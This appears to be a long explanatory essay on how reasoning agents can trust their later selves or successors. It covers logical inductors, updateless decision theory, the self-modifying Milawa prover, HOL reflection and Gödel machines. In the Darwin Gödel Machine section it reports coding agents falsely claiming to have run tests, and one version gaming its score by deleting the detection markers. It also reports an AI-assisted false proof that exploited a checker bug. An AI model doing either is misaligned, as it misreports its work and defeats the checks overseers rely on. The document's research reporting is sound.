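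Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it forecasts a 1 with probability near 0.3 again and again, about 30 percent of those bits turn out to be 1. When an adversary always writes the bit that the predictor considers less likely, calibration forces the forecasts to tend to ½, the probability that every reflective oracle gives the inverting program. If the predictor gave 1 a probability below 0.4 infinitely often, all those bits would be 1, and the forecasts would be badly calibrated. The same argument excludes forecasts that are any fixed distance from ½ infinitely often.

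## Do agents that estimate instead of prove come to trust their later selves?

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not constrain an agent that acts on probabilities. The theorem's proof extends to probabilities only if the agent knows its own probabilities exactly, without even a small error.

An agent can obey the laws of probability and still treat its later opinions as noise, so the failure of an impossibility proof does not establish trust. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* also notes that programs that rely on Löb's theorem to cooperate lose that argument when they move to probabilities. Showing that an agent trusts its later self requires a definite way of forming probabilities, and a proof that a reasoner who forms them this way comes to rely on its later ones.

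### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives such a method for a reasoner that has axioms but has not worked out all their consequences. Coherent probabilities cannot describe this reasoner. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact is a theorem, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating the digit.

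The method treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ has a share that pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On day n the reasoner must buy or sell these shares at the price ℙₙ(φ). Meanwhile a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that places an order on each day n, computed in time polynomial in n. The order may depend on all prices up to that day, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly. The trader's holdings on day n have a value for each way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

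A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. A market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents is not a logical inductor, because a trader can buy one share a day and, once the theorem appears, makes 50 cents on every share. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose T proves φ ∨ ψ but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost 5 dollars in total and are worth at least 10 dollars once the process publishes φ ∨ ψ.

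Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their program sets the prices as follows:

1. It combines the traders, each held to a budget, into one large trader.
2. On day n it reads the large trader's order as a function of the prices. It considers the map that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1.
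3. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost 1 dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit whatever is true.
4. The program searches for rational prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain is then at most 1 dollar.

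Continuity is essential for sentences about the market itself. Let χ be equivalent to "the price of χ is below 50 cents today". A trader that bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would leave no price at which the market could settle. If a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many useful properties, including provability induction, from the requirement that no such trader exploits the prices. If a polynomial-time program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then ℙₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If the price fell below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying a share, waiting for the proof and collecting the dollar. For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, even though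 T cannot prove this in general. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the output on input n being 0, 1 or 2 still tends to 1, possibly long before anyone could finish running the program on that input.

### Three theorems about the inductor's own reasoning

Let T be a consistent theory with checkable axioms that can represent every computable function, and let ℙ be a logical inductor for T. The first theorem concerns consistency. For every computable function f,

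ℙₙ("T has no proof of ⊥ with f(n) or fewer symbols") → 1 as n → ∞.

Each of these sentences is true and can be confirmed by a finite calculation, so T proves it. By provability induction, the inductor's probabilities for these sentences then approach 1, however fast f grows. This trust extends even to stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, the probabilities that an inductor working from PA assigns to ZFC having no short proof of a contradiction also approach 1.

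A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would do this too. But a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If a polynomial-time program lists inconsistent theories, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being consistent tends to 0 as n grows, even when the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

The probability of the general sentence Con(T), however, converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, because T neither proves nor refutes it, and a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that its theory leaves open. (If T is unsound and refutes Con(T), the probability converges to 0.) This is consistent with the second incompleteness theorem. The inductor is confident that any finite range of T's proofs it can name contains no contradiction, but it leaves open that a nonstandard number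 codes a proof of one.

The second theorem concerns the inductor's own prices. Take a sequence of sentences φₙ that a polynomial-time program can write out, bounds aₙ and bₙ that it can calculate from the prices so far, and positive rational tolerances δₙ, also efficiently computable, that tend to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also tending to 0, such that for every n:

- If ℙₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the inductor gives "aₙ < ℙₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ on day n.
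- If ℙₙ(φₙ) is not between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, it gives that sentence a probability below εₙ.

The 2013 system of Christiano and his colleagues assigned probability 1 to every true statement that one of its own probabilities lay in a given open interval, but it had infinitely small errors and was uncomputable. A logical inductor is computable, and its errors are ordinary numbers that shrink with time. It handles the paradoxical sentences in much the same way. If T proves χₙ ↔ (ℙₙ(χₙ) < p) for a fixed rational p between 0 and 1, then the price ℙₙ(χₙ) tends to p. If the price stayed well below p, χₙ would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price stayed well above p, χₙ would be false and they would sell.

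### Trusting tomorrow's prices

The third theorem compares today's prices with those of a later day f(n). The function f must satisfy f(n) > n, and a program must be able to compute it in time polynomial in f(n). Let φₙ be efficiently computable sentences as before, and let pₙ be probabilities that a program can calculate efficiently from the prices up to day n. Define a weight wₙ that is 0 if the later price ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) is at most pₙ, is 1 if that price exceeds pₙ by more than a small margin, and rises in a straight line in between. (The margins must be positive, rational and efficiently computable.) Write 𝔼ₙ for the inductor's expected value on day n, and 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

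𝔼ₙ(1(φₙ) · wₙ) ≥ pₙ · 𝔼ₙ(wₙ) − εₙ, where εₙ → 0.

Dividing by 𝔼ₙ(wₙ) shows roughly what the theorem means. Conditional on later giving φₙ a probability above 95 percent, the inductor now gives φₙ a probability of about 95 percent or more, even if its current unconditional probability for φₙ is low. The division makes sense only if 𝔼ₙ(wₙ) does not shrink to 0. If it does shrink to 0, because the inductor gives the later opinion less and less probability, the error term can exceed both sides, and the theorem gives no useful bound.

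The weight has to rise gradually because a sharp threshold would make the claim false. Let φₙ be equivalent to "on day f(n), the price of φₙ will be below ½". Conditional on the later price being ½ or more, the inductor should give φₙ probability near 0, because that condition makes φₙ false. With the gradual weight, the condition is only that the later price is slightly above ½, within some margin of error, so a probability of about ½ is reasonable.

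The table sets this beside local reflection, □φ → φ.

| | Local reflection | Self-trust of a logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | T proves φ | The price of φₙ on day f(n) will exceed pₙ |
| Conclusion | φ is true | φₙ has probability of at least about pₙ |
| Link between them | "If … then", in every model of T | An average over cases, weighted by today's probabilities |
| Who relies on whom | T on all of T's proofs | Day n on one later day |
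| Sentences covered | Every sentence | Any sequence that a program can write out efficiently |
| Error allowed | None | An error that tends to 0 |
| Who can have it | Only a theory that proves every sentence | Every logical inductor for a consistent theory |

In the puzzle of the two registers, an agent that acted only on proof had to leave the registers alone. An agent that estimates can gain by trusting its later self. Suppose it faces a new puzzle of this kind each day and can leave the puzzle to its later self, who will write a pair only if the price of "the pair I write is correct" is above 0.99. If the agent trusts that later price, it expects to gain at least 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.80 dollars each time its later self writes a pair, even if it doesn't know in advance which pair that will be.

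But the theorem guarantees trust only eventually, with no bound on how long the errors take to become small. An agent can't use it to determine whether its trust is already justified on a particular day. The theorem also requires the later reasoner to be the same market on a later day, running the same program, so a parent can't apply it to a better program it wants to install.

### Acting on the prices

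Agents also choose actions, which affect what later prices are about. One restricted tiling theorem concerns an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between 0 and 1 on every turn. Its utility is a known computable function of the whole infinite sequence of choices, and choices far in the future matter less and less. On each turn it takes the action with the higher expected utility, given its past choices and the assumption that it will keep choosing for itself.

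According to the theorem, the agent expects, in the limit, to do at least as well by choosing for itself as by letting any efficient program B choose for a fixed number of turns and then taking over again. For one turn, this follows from the agent's rule. For several turns, the agent would expect, just before B's last choice, to do at least as well by choosing for itself, so letting B make one fewer choice is at least as good. The same argument then removes B's other choices one at a time. Each of these steps needs another property of logical inductors, that today's expectation of a quantity approximately equals today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation of it.

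The proof makes the strong assumption that the agent assigns the same expected utility to "whatever I choose next" as to the particular action it will choose, even in situations where another program made its recent choices. This assumption can fail in a hostile environment. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment rewards every action except the one the agent actually takes. The agent then expects 0 from "whatever I choose" but may expect ½ from each action considered separately.

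Several limits on the theorem seem hard to remove:

- B's choices must be easy to work out in advance. The theorem therefore excludes programs that look at the agent's prices, including an improved version of the agent itself.
- A logical inductor learns from what it does, so it can remain badly wrong about actions it never takes. Rewriting its own code is usually one of these.
- Utility depends on the actions alone, so the theorem does not cover worlds where someone predicts the agent and responds to the prediction.
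- The number of turns is fixed. Each further turn adds another approximate equality, and if new ones arrive every day, there may never be a day when all of them are accurate enough. A swimmer heading for an island that keeps receding has the same trouble: a little doubt about each stroke can make it unwise to set out.

### Updateless agents

Demski and colleagues obtain a broader result by ignoring the time and computation that thinking takes and changing the decision rule. In their definition, one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. Such trust fails for many ordinary agents. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth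 ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars. After heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that updates its probabilities on the result refuses. Before the toss, that agent would rewrite itself to pay if it could, so its design does not tile. *Seeking Collaborators* presents tiling as a useful test of decision theories because it eliminates many that otherwise look good.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, passes this test by never updating its probabilities on what it observes. In every situation, the agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays. UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately. When it observes o, it picks the action a that maximises E(u | I respond to o with a), where u is its utility and E is the expectation under its prior probabilities.

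Choosing each response separately can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent must press a green or a red button twice, with its memory erased in between, and knows each time which try it is on. Two greens earn 10 dollars, two reds earn 5, and a mixture earns nothing. If UDT 1.0's prior makes red likely on the other try, it presses red. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole table of responses at once and presses green both times.

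Tiling follows almost immediately for UDT 1.1 if utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. A policy that includes self-modifications then does exactly as well as one that behaves the same way without them, so no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every other policy. But UDT 1.1 violates the Vingean principle, because it settles all its actions in one calculation and never has to rely on a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

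### The tiling theorem for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 leaves later choices to later calculations. Demski and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Let m be a self-modifying action available at an observation o, and let m′ be an ordinary action that looks the same from outside. For example, m might be a robot changing its circuits with a soldering iron, and m′ might be the robot only pretending to change them.

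- Limited self-modification: m fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, o₂, as some action c that is not itself self-modifying.
- Fairness: the agent expects the same utility from m as from taking m′ at o and c at o₂.
- Faith in the joint maximum: consider the pair of actions, one at o and one at o₂, with the highest expected utility. The agent expects at least as much if it takes its best action at o and knows only that its action at o₂ will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which action that is.
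- Coordination: the agent is certain that the best action at o₂, considered alone, is also the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that its response to every observation will be whatever UDT 1.0 selects.

The proof compares m with the best ordinary action at o:

1. By fairness, m has the same expected utility as m′ at o together with c at o₂.
2. This is at most what the agent expects from the best ordinary action at o together with c at o₂, because m′ is one of the ordinary actions.
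3. That in turn is at most the expected utility of the best pair.
4. By faith in the joint maximum, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action at o together with "at o₂, whichever action belongs to the best pair".
5. By coordination, the quoted phrase can become "at o₂, whichever action is best on its own".
6. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do this at o₂, so the phrase adds nothing. What remains is the expected utility of the best ordinary action at o.

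So m is no better than the best ordinary action. An agent can conclude this without knowing what it will do at o₂, which satisfies the Vingean principle. It also does not need a reflection principle, because both selves evaluate actions by the same prior and utility, and the earlier self only has to judge whether the later one will do well by that standard.

The theorem assumes logical omniscience mainly at line 4. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose the prior values action A at 10 and action B at 0, but a limited agent has not yet worked out that its rule will select A and considers either equally likely. It then values "whatever I select" at 5. Forcing A looks worth 10, so the agent would rather modify itself. Lines 5 and 6 also require the agent to be certain of its own expectations, but the 2013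 system allows such self-knowledge only with infinitely small errors. Demski and colleagues suggest reworking the theorem inside that system, but note that the result would still describe an uncomputable agent.

The faith assumption is an inequality, so an agent that overrates its later choices satisfies it just as well as one that judges them correctly. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the agent's trust in its later self is justified. It shows only that the agent will not modify itself, except possibly when the expected utilities are equal.

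Demski and colleagues also prove a simpler theorem for UDT 1.0 that needs only two assumptions. The first, also used for UDT 1.1, is that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. The second is that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its responses also looks at least as good when judged separately. They find this theorem unsatisfying because the second assumption comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

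### Limited thinkers and imperfect modifications

An updateless agent could use a logical inductor's probabilities instead of being logically omniscient, but it would always rely on its prior, and the inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. The agent would therefore have to act as if it had updated on its later reasoning whenever that was to its advantage.

In a variant of counterfactual mugging, UDT 1.1 behaves as Demski and colleagues want. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the chance of heads, and pays if the estimate is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them and pays. No one has yet found conditions that make an agent treat its own calculations the way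 UDT 1.1 treats the practice tosses.

Another problem is that UDT has to weigh every state of belief it might reach, but a sentence listing all of an inductor's prices on some day is longer than any sentence it prices that day. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary update on learning the new prices. Eisenstat's conditions are too weak as they stand, because being certain that prices will never change is one way to meet them. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would give a tiling theorem.

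Abram Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication and Trust* (2025), relaxes a different idealisation. The earlier theorem treats self-modifying actions as a separate class, with known effects that never fail. In the new paper, every action has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In his writing notes, Demski traces the work to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of a UDT agent could communicate with one another. He regards the result as an incremental improvement.

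### Why an updateless agent might still rewrite itself

The fairness assumption faces a direct objection. Suppose that tomorrow an agent can send 5 dollars to a distant stranger, who can send the agent 20. The agent's prior strongly correlates its choice tomorrow with the stranger's, so tomorrow's agent will pay, taking its own payment as evidence that the stranger pays too. But the agent's decision today about whether to rewrite itself may not be evidence about the stranger's choice. If it isn't, today's agent expects the stranger to pay either way, and it can save 5 dollars by forcing tomorrow's agent to refuse.

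This case does not refute the theorem, because the theorem assumes fairness, and fairness forbids forcing a refusal and refusing from having different expected utilities, as they do here. A defender of that assumption can say that a reasonable problem should reward what an agent does, not how it came to do it. But the correlations are part of the agent's beliefs, and they may well differ between the earlier choice and the later one. A person who programs an AI today probably decides much as other people do, while the choice of a far more capable system a thousand years later may correlate mainly with the choices of other such systems.

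Designers might also want an agent to revise its prior. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* notes that UDT in some senses does not learn, and describes attempts to allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The tiling proof relied on the agent judging its earlier and later choices by one fixed standard, and an agent that accepts such changes no longer does this.

### Estimates that cannot predict their own errors

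Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu approach self-trust through estimates of individual quantities. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), they describe a heuristic estimator, a program G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). The arguments need not be proofs, and later arguments can overturn the estimate. The estimator treats two quantities as independent until an argument connects them.

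Twin primes illustrate the method. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime, so if the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in 190. An argument that n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even doubles the estimate, to about one in 95. A second argument, about divisibility by 3, lowers it by a quarter, to about one in 127.

The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, followed this with *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of the requirement is

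G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π contains all the arguments in Π′.

Here the estimator, given only the arguments in Π′, estimates what its estimate of Y would be given those in Π. The result must equal its current estimate of Y. If it expected further arguments about twin primes to raise its estimate on average, it should have raised the estimate already.

Logical inductors have a similar property, but only in the limit and for sequences of sentences. The equation requires exact agreement for each expression and each set of arguments, which would help an agent that has to decide now. So far it is a requirement on an ideal estimator, and even checking whether a given estimator meets it is difficult. ARC has since developed fairly general methods of mechanistic estimation, which use the structure of a problem instead of random samples. These methods are competitive with sampling on problems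 that reduce to the expected value of random products.

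## How do working self-modifying provers and programs establish trust?

Some working programs change their own reasoning, and their designers had to decide what a program must prove before each change. The Milawa theorem prover replaces its own proof checker ten times as it starts up. Its logic deals with recursive functions on numbers, symbols and pairs, and allows induction up to ε₀, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to it.

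### A prover that replaces its own checker

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 lines define a checker that accepts only proofs written out in full, using a few primitive rules. Even swapping the two halves of "A or B" takes a small derivation:

1. A ∨ B, which is given.
2. ¬A ∨ A, which is an axiom.
3. B ∨ A, from lines 1 and 2 by the cut rule (from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, infer B ∨ C).

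The Level 2 checker accepts the swap as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts. Before the kernel will install it, the user must prove a sentence called the fidelity claim, and the current checker must accept the proof:

if the new checker accepts something as a proof of φ, then the original checker accepts some proof of φ.

For the swap, Davis wrote a function that takes any full proof of A ∨ B and adds lines 2 and 3, then proved that the original checker always accepts the extended proof. The same method works for much larger shortcuts, including whole strategies for simplifying formulas. On Kookamara, Davis describes the result as a chain in which each checker verifies the next.

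The intermediate levels are needed because proofs at the lower levels are so long. The fidelity proof for Level 2 takes up 1.7 gigabytes, and a direct proof for Level 11 would be far too large to write. Davis and Myreen compare the levels on one theorem about a routine that evaluates expressions. Its proof fills about 8.3 billion memory cells and takes nearly nine hours to check at Level 2, but fills only 27 million and takes under three minutes at Level 11. Attempts to construct the proof at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes.

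### Why Löb's theorem does not block the switch

Here □φ means that the original checker accepts a proof of φ, and □′φ means that the new checker does. The fidelity claim is □′φ → □φ, for every φ. Löb's theorem restricts a different claim, □φ → φ, whose conclusion has no box. Milawa only has to prove that proofs the new checker accepts can be turned into proofs the original accepts. For an exact copy of the checker, this is the tautology □φ → □φ. The logic also stays the same at every level, so this chain does not lose logical strength, unlike the descent from PA+7.

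However, once the kernel has switched to the new checker, it records φ as a theorem whenever that checker accepts a proof of φ, although it has only established □φ in the old logic. This is Parikh's rule again, which is harmless in a Σ₁-sound theory but can make a merely consistent theory inconsistent. For example, the theory U, which is PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", proves that U is inconsistent and therefore that U proves every sentence. A kernel for U could then prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts anything, install that checker, and accept 0 = 0′.

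Milawa cannot rule this out for itself. To prove that every switch it might allow is safe, it would have to prove □□⊥ → □⊥, an instance of reflection that no Σ₁-sound theory proves about itself. Davis and Myreen instead used a separate proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system written for the purpose, runs the code correctly. Their final theorem states that the kernel never proves a false statement, whatever switches the user makes. Anyone relying on it still has to trust HOL4, as well as a model of part of the x86 instruction set and a small unverified program that sets up the memory.

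The fidelity claim lets Milawa switch to a faster checker but not a stronger one, because every theorem of the new checker is already a theorem of the old one. A switch therefore cannot add an axiom, even a true one such as the consistency of the old logic. The fidelity claim would not be enough for the parent in the Löbian obstacle either. If a successor acts only on proofs that a faithful checker accepts, the parent can conclude □Safe(b) for each action b that the successor takes, but not Safe(b). Payor's successor bot needs less, because its rule requires only that a proof exist.

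### What proof assistants can prove about themselves

Milawa's soundness proof used a different prover, but several proof assistants have been used to prove results about their own logic. By the second incompleteness theorem, any such consistency proof must either assume something extra or omit part of the logic.

In 2006, John Harrison used the theorem prover HOL Light, whose kernel is about 400 lines long, to check its own logic. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which has variables for functions and sets as well as for individual objects. In unmodified HOL Light, Harrison proved that the logic without its axiom of infinity is consistent. He then added an axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets and proved the full logic consistent. He used a simplified model of the kernel that left out definitions. In 2014, Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens added definitions,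 working in HOL4, and produced a verified implementation of the kernel. Their soundness proof assumes that some type in HOL behaves like a universe of set theory.

In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues published a checker for the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq) that they had proved correct in Coq itself. They assumed that every computation in Coq's logic ends, a property called strong normalisation. Strong normalisation implies that the logic is consistent, so Coq cannot prove this property for its entire logic.

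Mario Carneiro proved Lean's logic consistent in 2019 by building models of it in set theory. The proof assumes ZFC and, for each number n, that there are n inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountably infinite size that can't be reached from smaller sets by taking all their subsets or by combining fewer than that many of them. Carneiro later wrote Lean4Lean, a Lean checker written in Lean itself, and began proving that it follows the logic.

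Someone who doubts the logic gains little from any of these proofs, since they rest on assumptions at least as strong as their conclusions. In practice, the proofs are useful for finding programming mistakes, which are much more common than contradictions in a well-studied logic. Sozeau and colleagues noted that Coq's developers had found about one critical bug a year in its kernel.

### Reflection in HOL

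A soundness theorem for the whole logic is still some distance from the step □φ → φ for a particular φ. It shows that whatever HOL proves is true in every model of HOL, and one then needs a model in which the coded sentence ⌜φ⌝ means the same as φ. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, automated the construction of such a model. Given φ, their software for HOL4 does the following:

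1. It translates φ into the coded copy of HOL.
2. It goes through the definitions that φ uses and builds a model that interprets each of them as the original does.
3. It works up from the smallest parts of φ, proving at each stage that the coded part and the original have matching meanings.
4. It combines this with the soundness theorem to get □φ → φ.

The software also produces uniform reflection, the version for formulas with a number variable. It can do this even when φ is false, because it proves only that □φ implies φ. The extra assumption is that some type μ has the size of an inaccessible cardinal and is larger than HOL's basic infinite type. Earlier work instead assumed a list of axioms for set theory, and MIRI describes the new assumption as simpler. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because □ stands for provability in HOL without the extra assumption.

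For the same reason, the result cannot simply be repeated. Suppose an operating system may replace itself with any version that comes with a proof of safety. If the new version has the same replacement rule, its safety proof also needs reflection, and therefore the assumption about μ, but the software cannot handle sentences that mention μ. If the inner proof assumes a different large type ν, the outer theorem must assume both ν and a larger μ, which is still one more large type than the inner proof needs.

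Fallenstein and Kumar deal with this by counting, as in parametric polymorphism. Let L(t) state that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before, with the smallest larger than the basic infinite type. (Their definition is slightly more general.) Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any versions it permits, behaves safely through t updates. Their software proves, for each v,

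□(∀t (L(t) → Safe(t, v))) → ∀t (L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)).

The first system installs v only when it has a proof of the sentence in the box. If L(t + 1) holds, the principle implies that any installed version is safe for t updates, so the first system is safe for t + 1 updates if it behaves safely until it hands over. The next version can use the same argument, since each handover uses up one cardinal and one update. No version has to fix t in advance.

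A person outside the first system must accept L(t) for every t to conclude that the system is safe for every number of updates. Fallenstein and Kumar obtain a model where L(t) holds for every t by assuming a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal κ with κ inaccessible cardinals below it. They implemented the principle but not an operating system that uses it. They also propose a prover like Milawa that would install a new checker when given a proof that the new checker accepts only true sentences, even if the old checker could not prove those sentences. Such a prover could gain new axioms, which Milawa's rule forbids.

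### Proof of benefit and benchmark scores

Milawa's changes have to preserve a set of theorems. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, has to show that a change is an improvement. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, its environment and the utility it should maximise. While one part of the machine works on ordinary tasks, another searches for a proof that

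switching to new program p now yields more expected utility than leaving the present program running.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine switches to a rewrite of its program if its search finds a proof that switching is better than leaving the present program running. The rewrite may affect any part of the program, including the proof search. Leaving the present program running includes any better rewrites the search might find later, so Schmidhuber could show that any switch the machine makes is the best choice available by its own axioms. The same comparison causes the problem Fallenstein and Soares found, because the machine cannot rule out its own inconsistency.

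Even without that difficulty, nobody knows how to prove that a typical change to a large program will be beneficial. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues gave this as their reason for dropping the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system rewrites a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit software. It begins with one agent that can run commands and edit files, and keeps an archive of every working version. In each round:

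1. It picks a parent from the archive. Higher scores raise a version's chance of selection, and having many offspring already lowers it.
2. A language model reads records of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new version attempts a sample of benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

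After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, while the first agent solved 20 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model did not change, so the gains came from better tools and procedures, such as more precise editing commands and comparing several attempted solutions.

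A program's score on a sample of tasks gives some evidence of how it will perform on similar tasks but doesn't guarantee its performance on any others, and a program can raise its score by interfering with the test. In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have run tests they had not run. The researchers detected these claims using markers in the tool-use records. One version of the system got a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the detection without fixing the fault.

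The agents could not edit the machine's language model, its method of choosing parents or its official scoring. Like Milawa, the machine changes itself around a fixed part, but that part is a test of performance rather than a definition of proof.

### Proofs have become cheaper

The argument that proof is impractical has since lost some force. Proving a large program correct used to take experts years. The original proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written by researchers at the company and at the verification firm Theorem, describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

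Claude began with the libraries' fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned the tests into mathematical specifications and proved that the compiled programs meet them. When it found a bug, it could correct the code and prove the corrected version safe. One bug appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

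The no-crash guarantees cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs do not show that a library does its job correctly.

Rocq checked the finished proofs, so none of this required anyone to trust Claude's reasoning. Löb's theorem allows this kind of checking, since PA already proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ" for each particular m. Mathematicians also rely on a proof checker for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how confidence in that proof rests on Lean's small kernel and on separate versions of the kernel in other programming languages.

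Those kernels are ordinary programs and can be wrong. In July 2026 an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's checker by exploiting a bug. The bug let a malicious program obtain a proof of any sentence. According to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers fixed it an hour after receiving a formal report. According to the Lean release notes (2026), nanoda, an independent checker, did not share the bug, but a single proof could exploit both this bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda. The notes separately describe another bug that the two checkers did share.

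A flaw in the proof checker matters more for a self-modifying agent than for a mathematician. An agent searching for anything the checker will accept may find a flaw in the checker before it finds a valid proof, and it would then install whatever change the false proof appeared to justify. A second checker helps, but somebody still has to decide which checkers to trust.

The libraries were also easier to verify than a successor would be. A specification such as "does not crash" is simple to state, and a decompression library does not contain a theorem prover whose later conclusions someone must trust. Nobody has a comparable specification of safe behaviour for a large neural network.

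### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Fallenstein has argued that a self-improving AI may need very high confidence in each change it makes to itself, because it could make billions of small changes. If the risks were independent, a 99 percent chance of getting through a billion changes without disaster would require an average risk of about one in 100 billion per change. Simple testing cannot establish a risk that low, since 95 percent confidence would take about 300 billion independent trials without a failure.

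People reason about themselves and each other without running into Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein argues that they don't do it reliably enough. A simulated human brain that tried to improve itself through billions of changes would probably either lose its original values or find that it could not be confident enough to continue. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew of that might provide that confidence.

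Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on program verification, found this too abstract. He argued that an AI can choose successors that are easy to check. For example, it can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever the successor might move the world from the first to the second. If no path of arrows leads from the current group to a harmful one, the successor is safe. A computer can always check whether such a path exists, and similar methods work well on complicated software. He also suggested requiring a safety proof with every change.

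Fallenstein agreed that many programs are easy to verify but pointed out that the obstacle arises once a proof is required. The first AI cannot avoid it by analysing its millionth successor, because nobody yet understands that successor's design. Steinhardt's diagram avoids the obstacle only if someone can draw the arrows without knowing what later programs will conclude, which is hard when those programs design others.

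A better answer is to keep a fixed core. Fallenstein and Kumar note that if every update must leave the replacement mechanism and its proof checker unchanged, people need to establish the checker's soundness and the reflection principle only once. The system never has to prove either. Much can still change around such a core. Milawa's final checker, for example, applies whole proof strategies that its first checker did not support. A shared core also undermines the calculation that assumes independent risks. A billion changes are no more dangerous than one if they all pass the same sound check, but a flaw in that check could let through a disastrous change at any point.

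Because the core is fixed, the system can never improve it, and designers must ensure that the system doesn't bypass it, for instance by building a second system without such a core. The Löbian obstacle therefore matters most for an AI that is free to redesign everything, including its standard of proof. Designers can avoid this obstacle if they can identify which part must stay fixed and keep it fixed.

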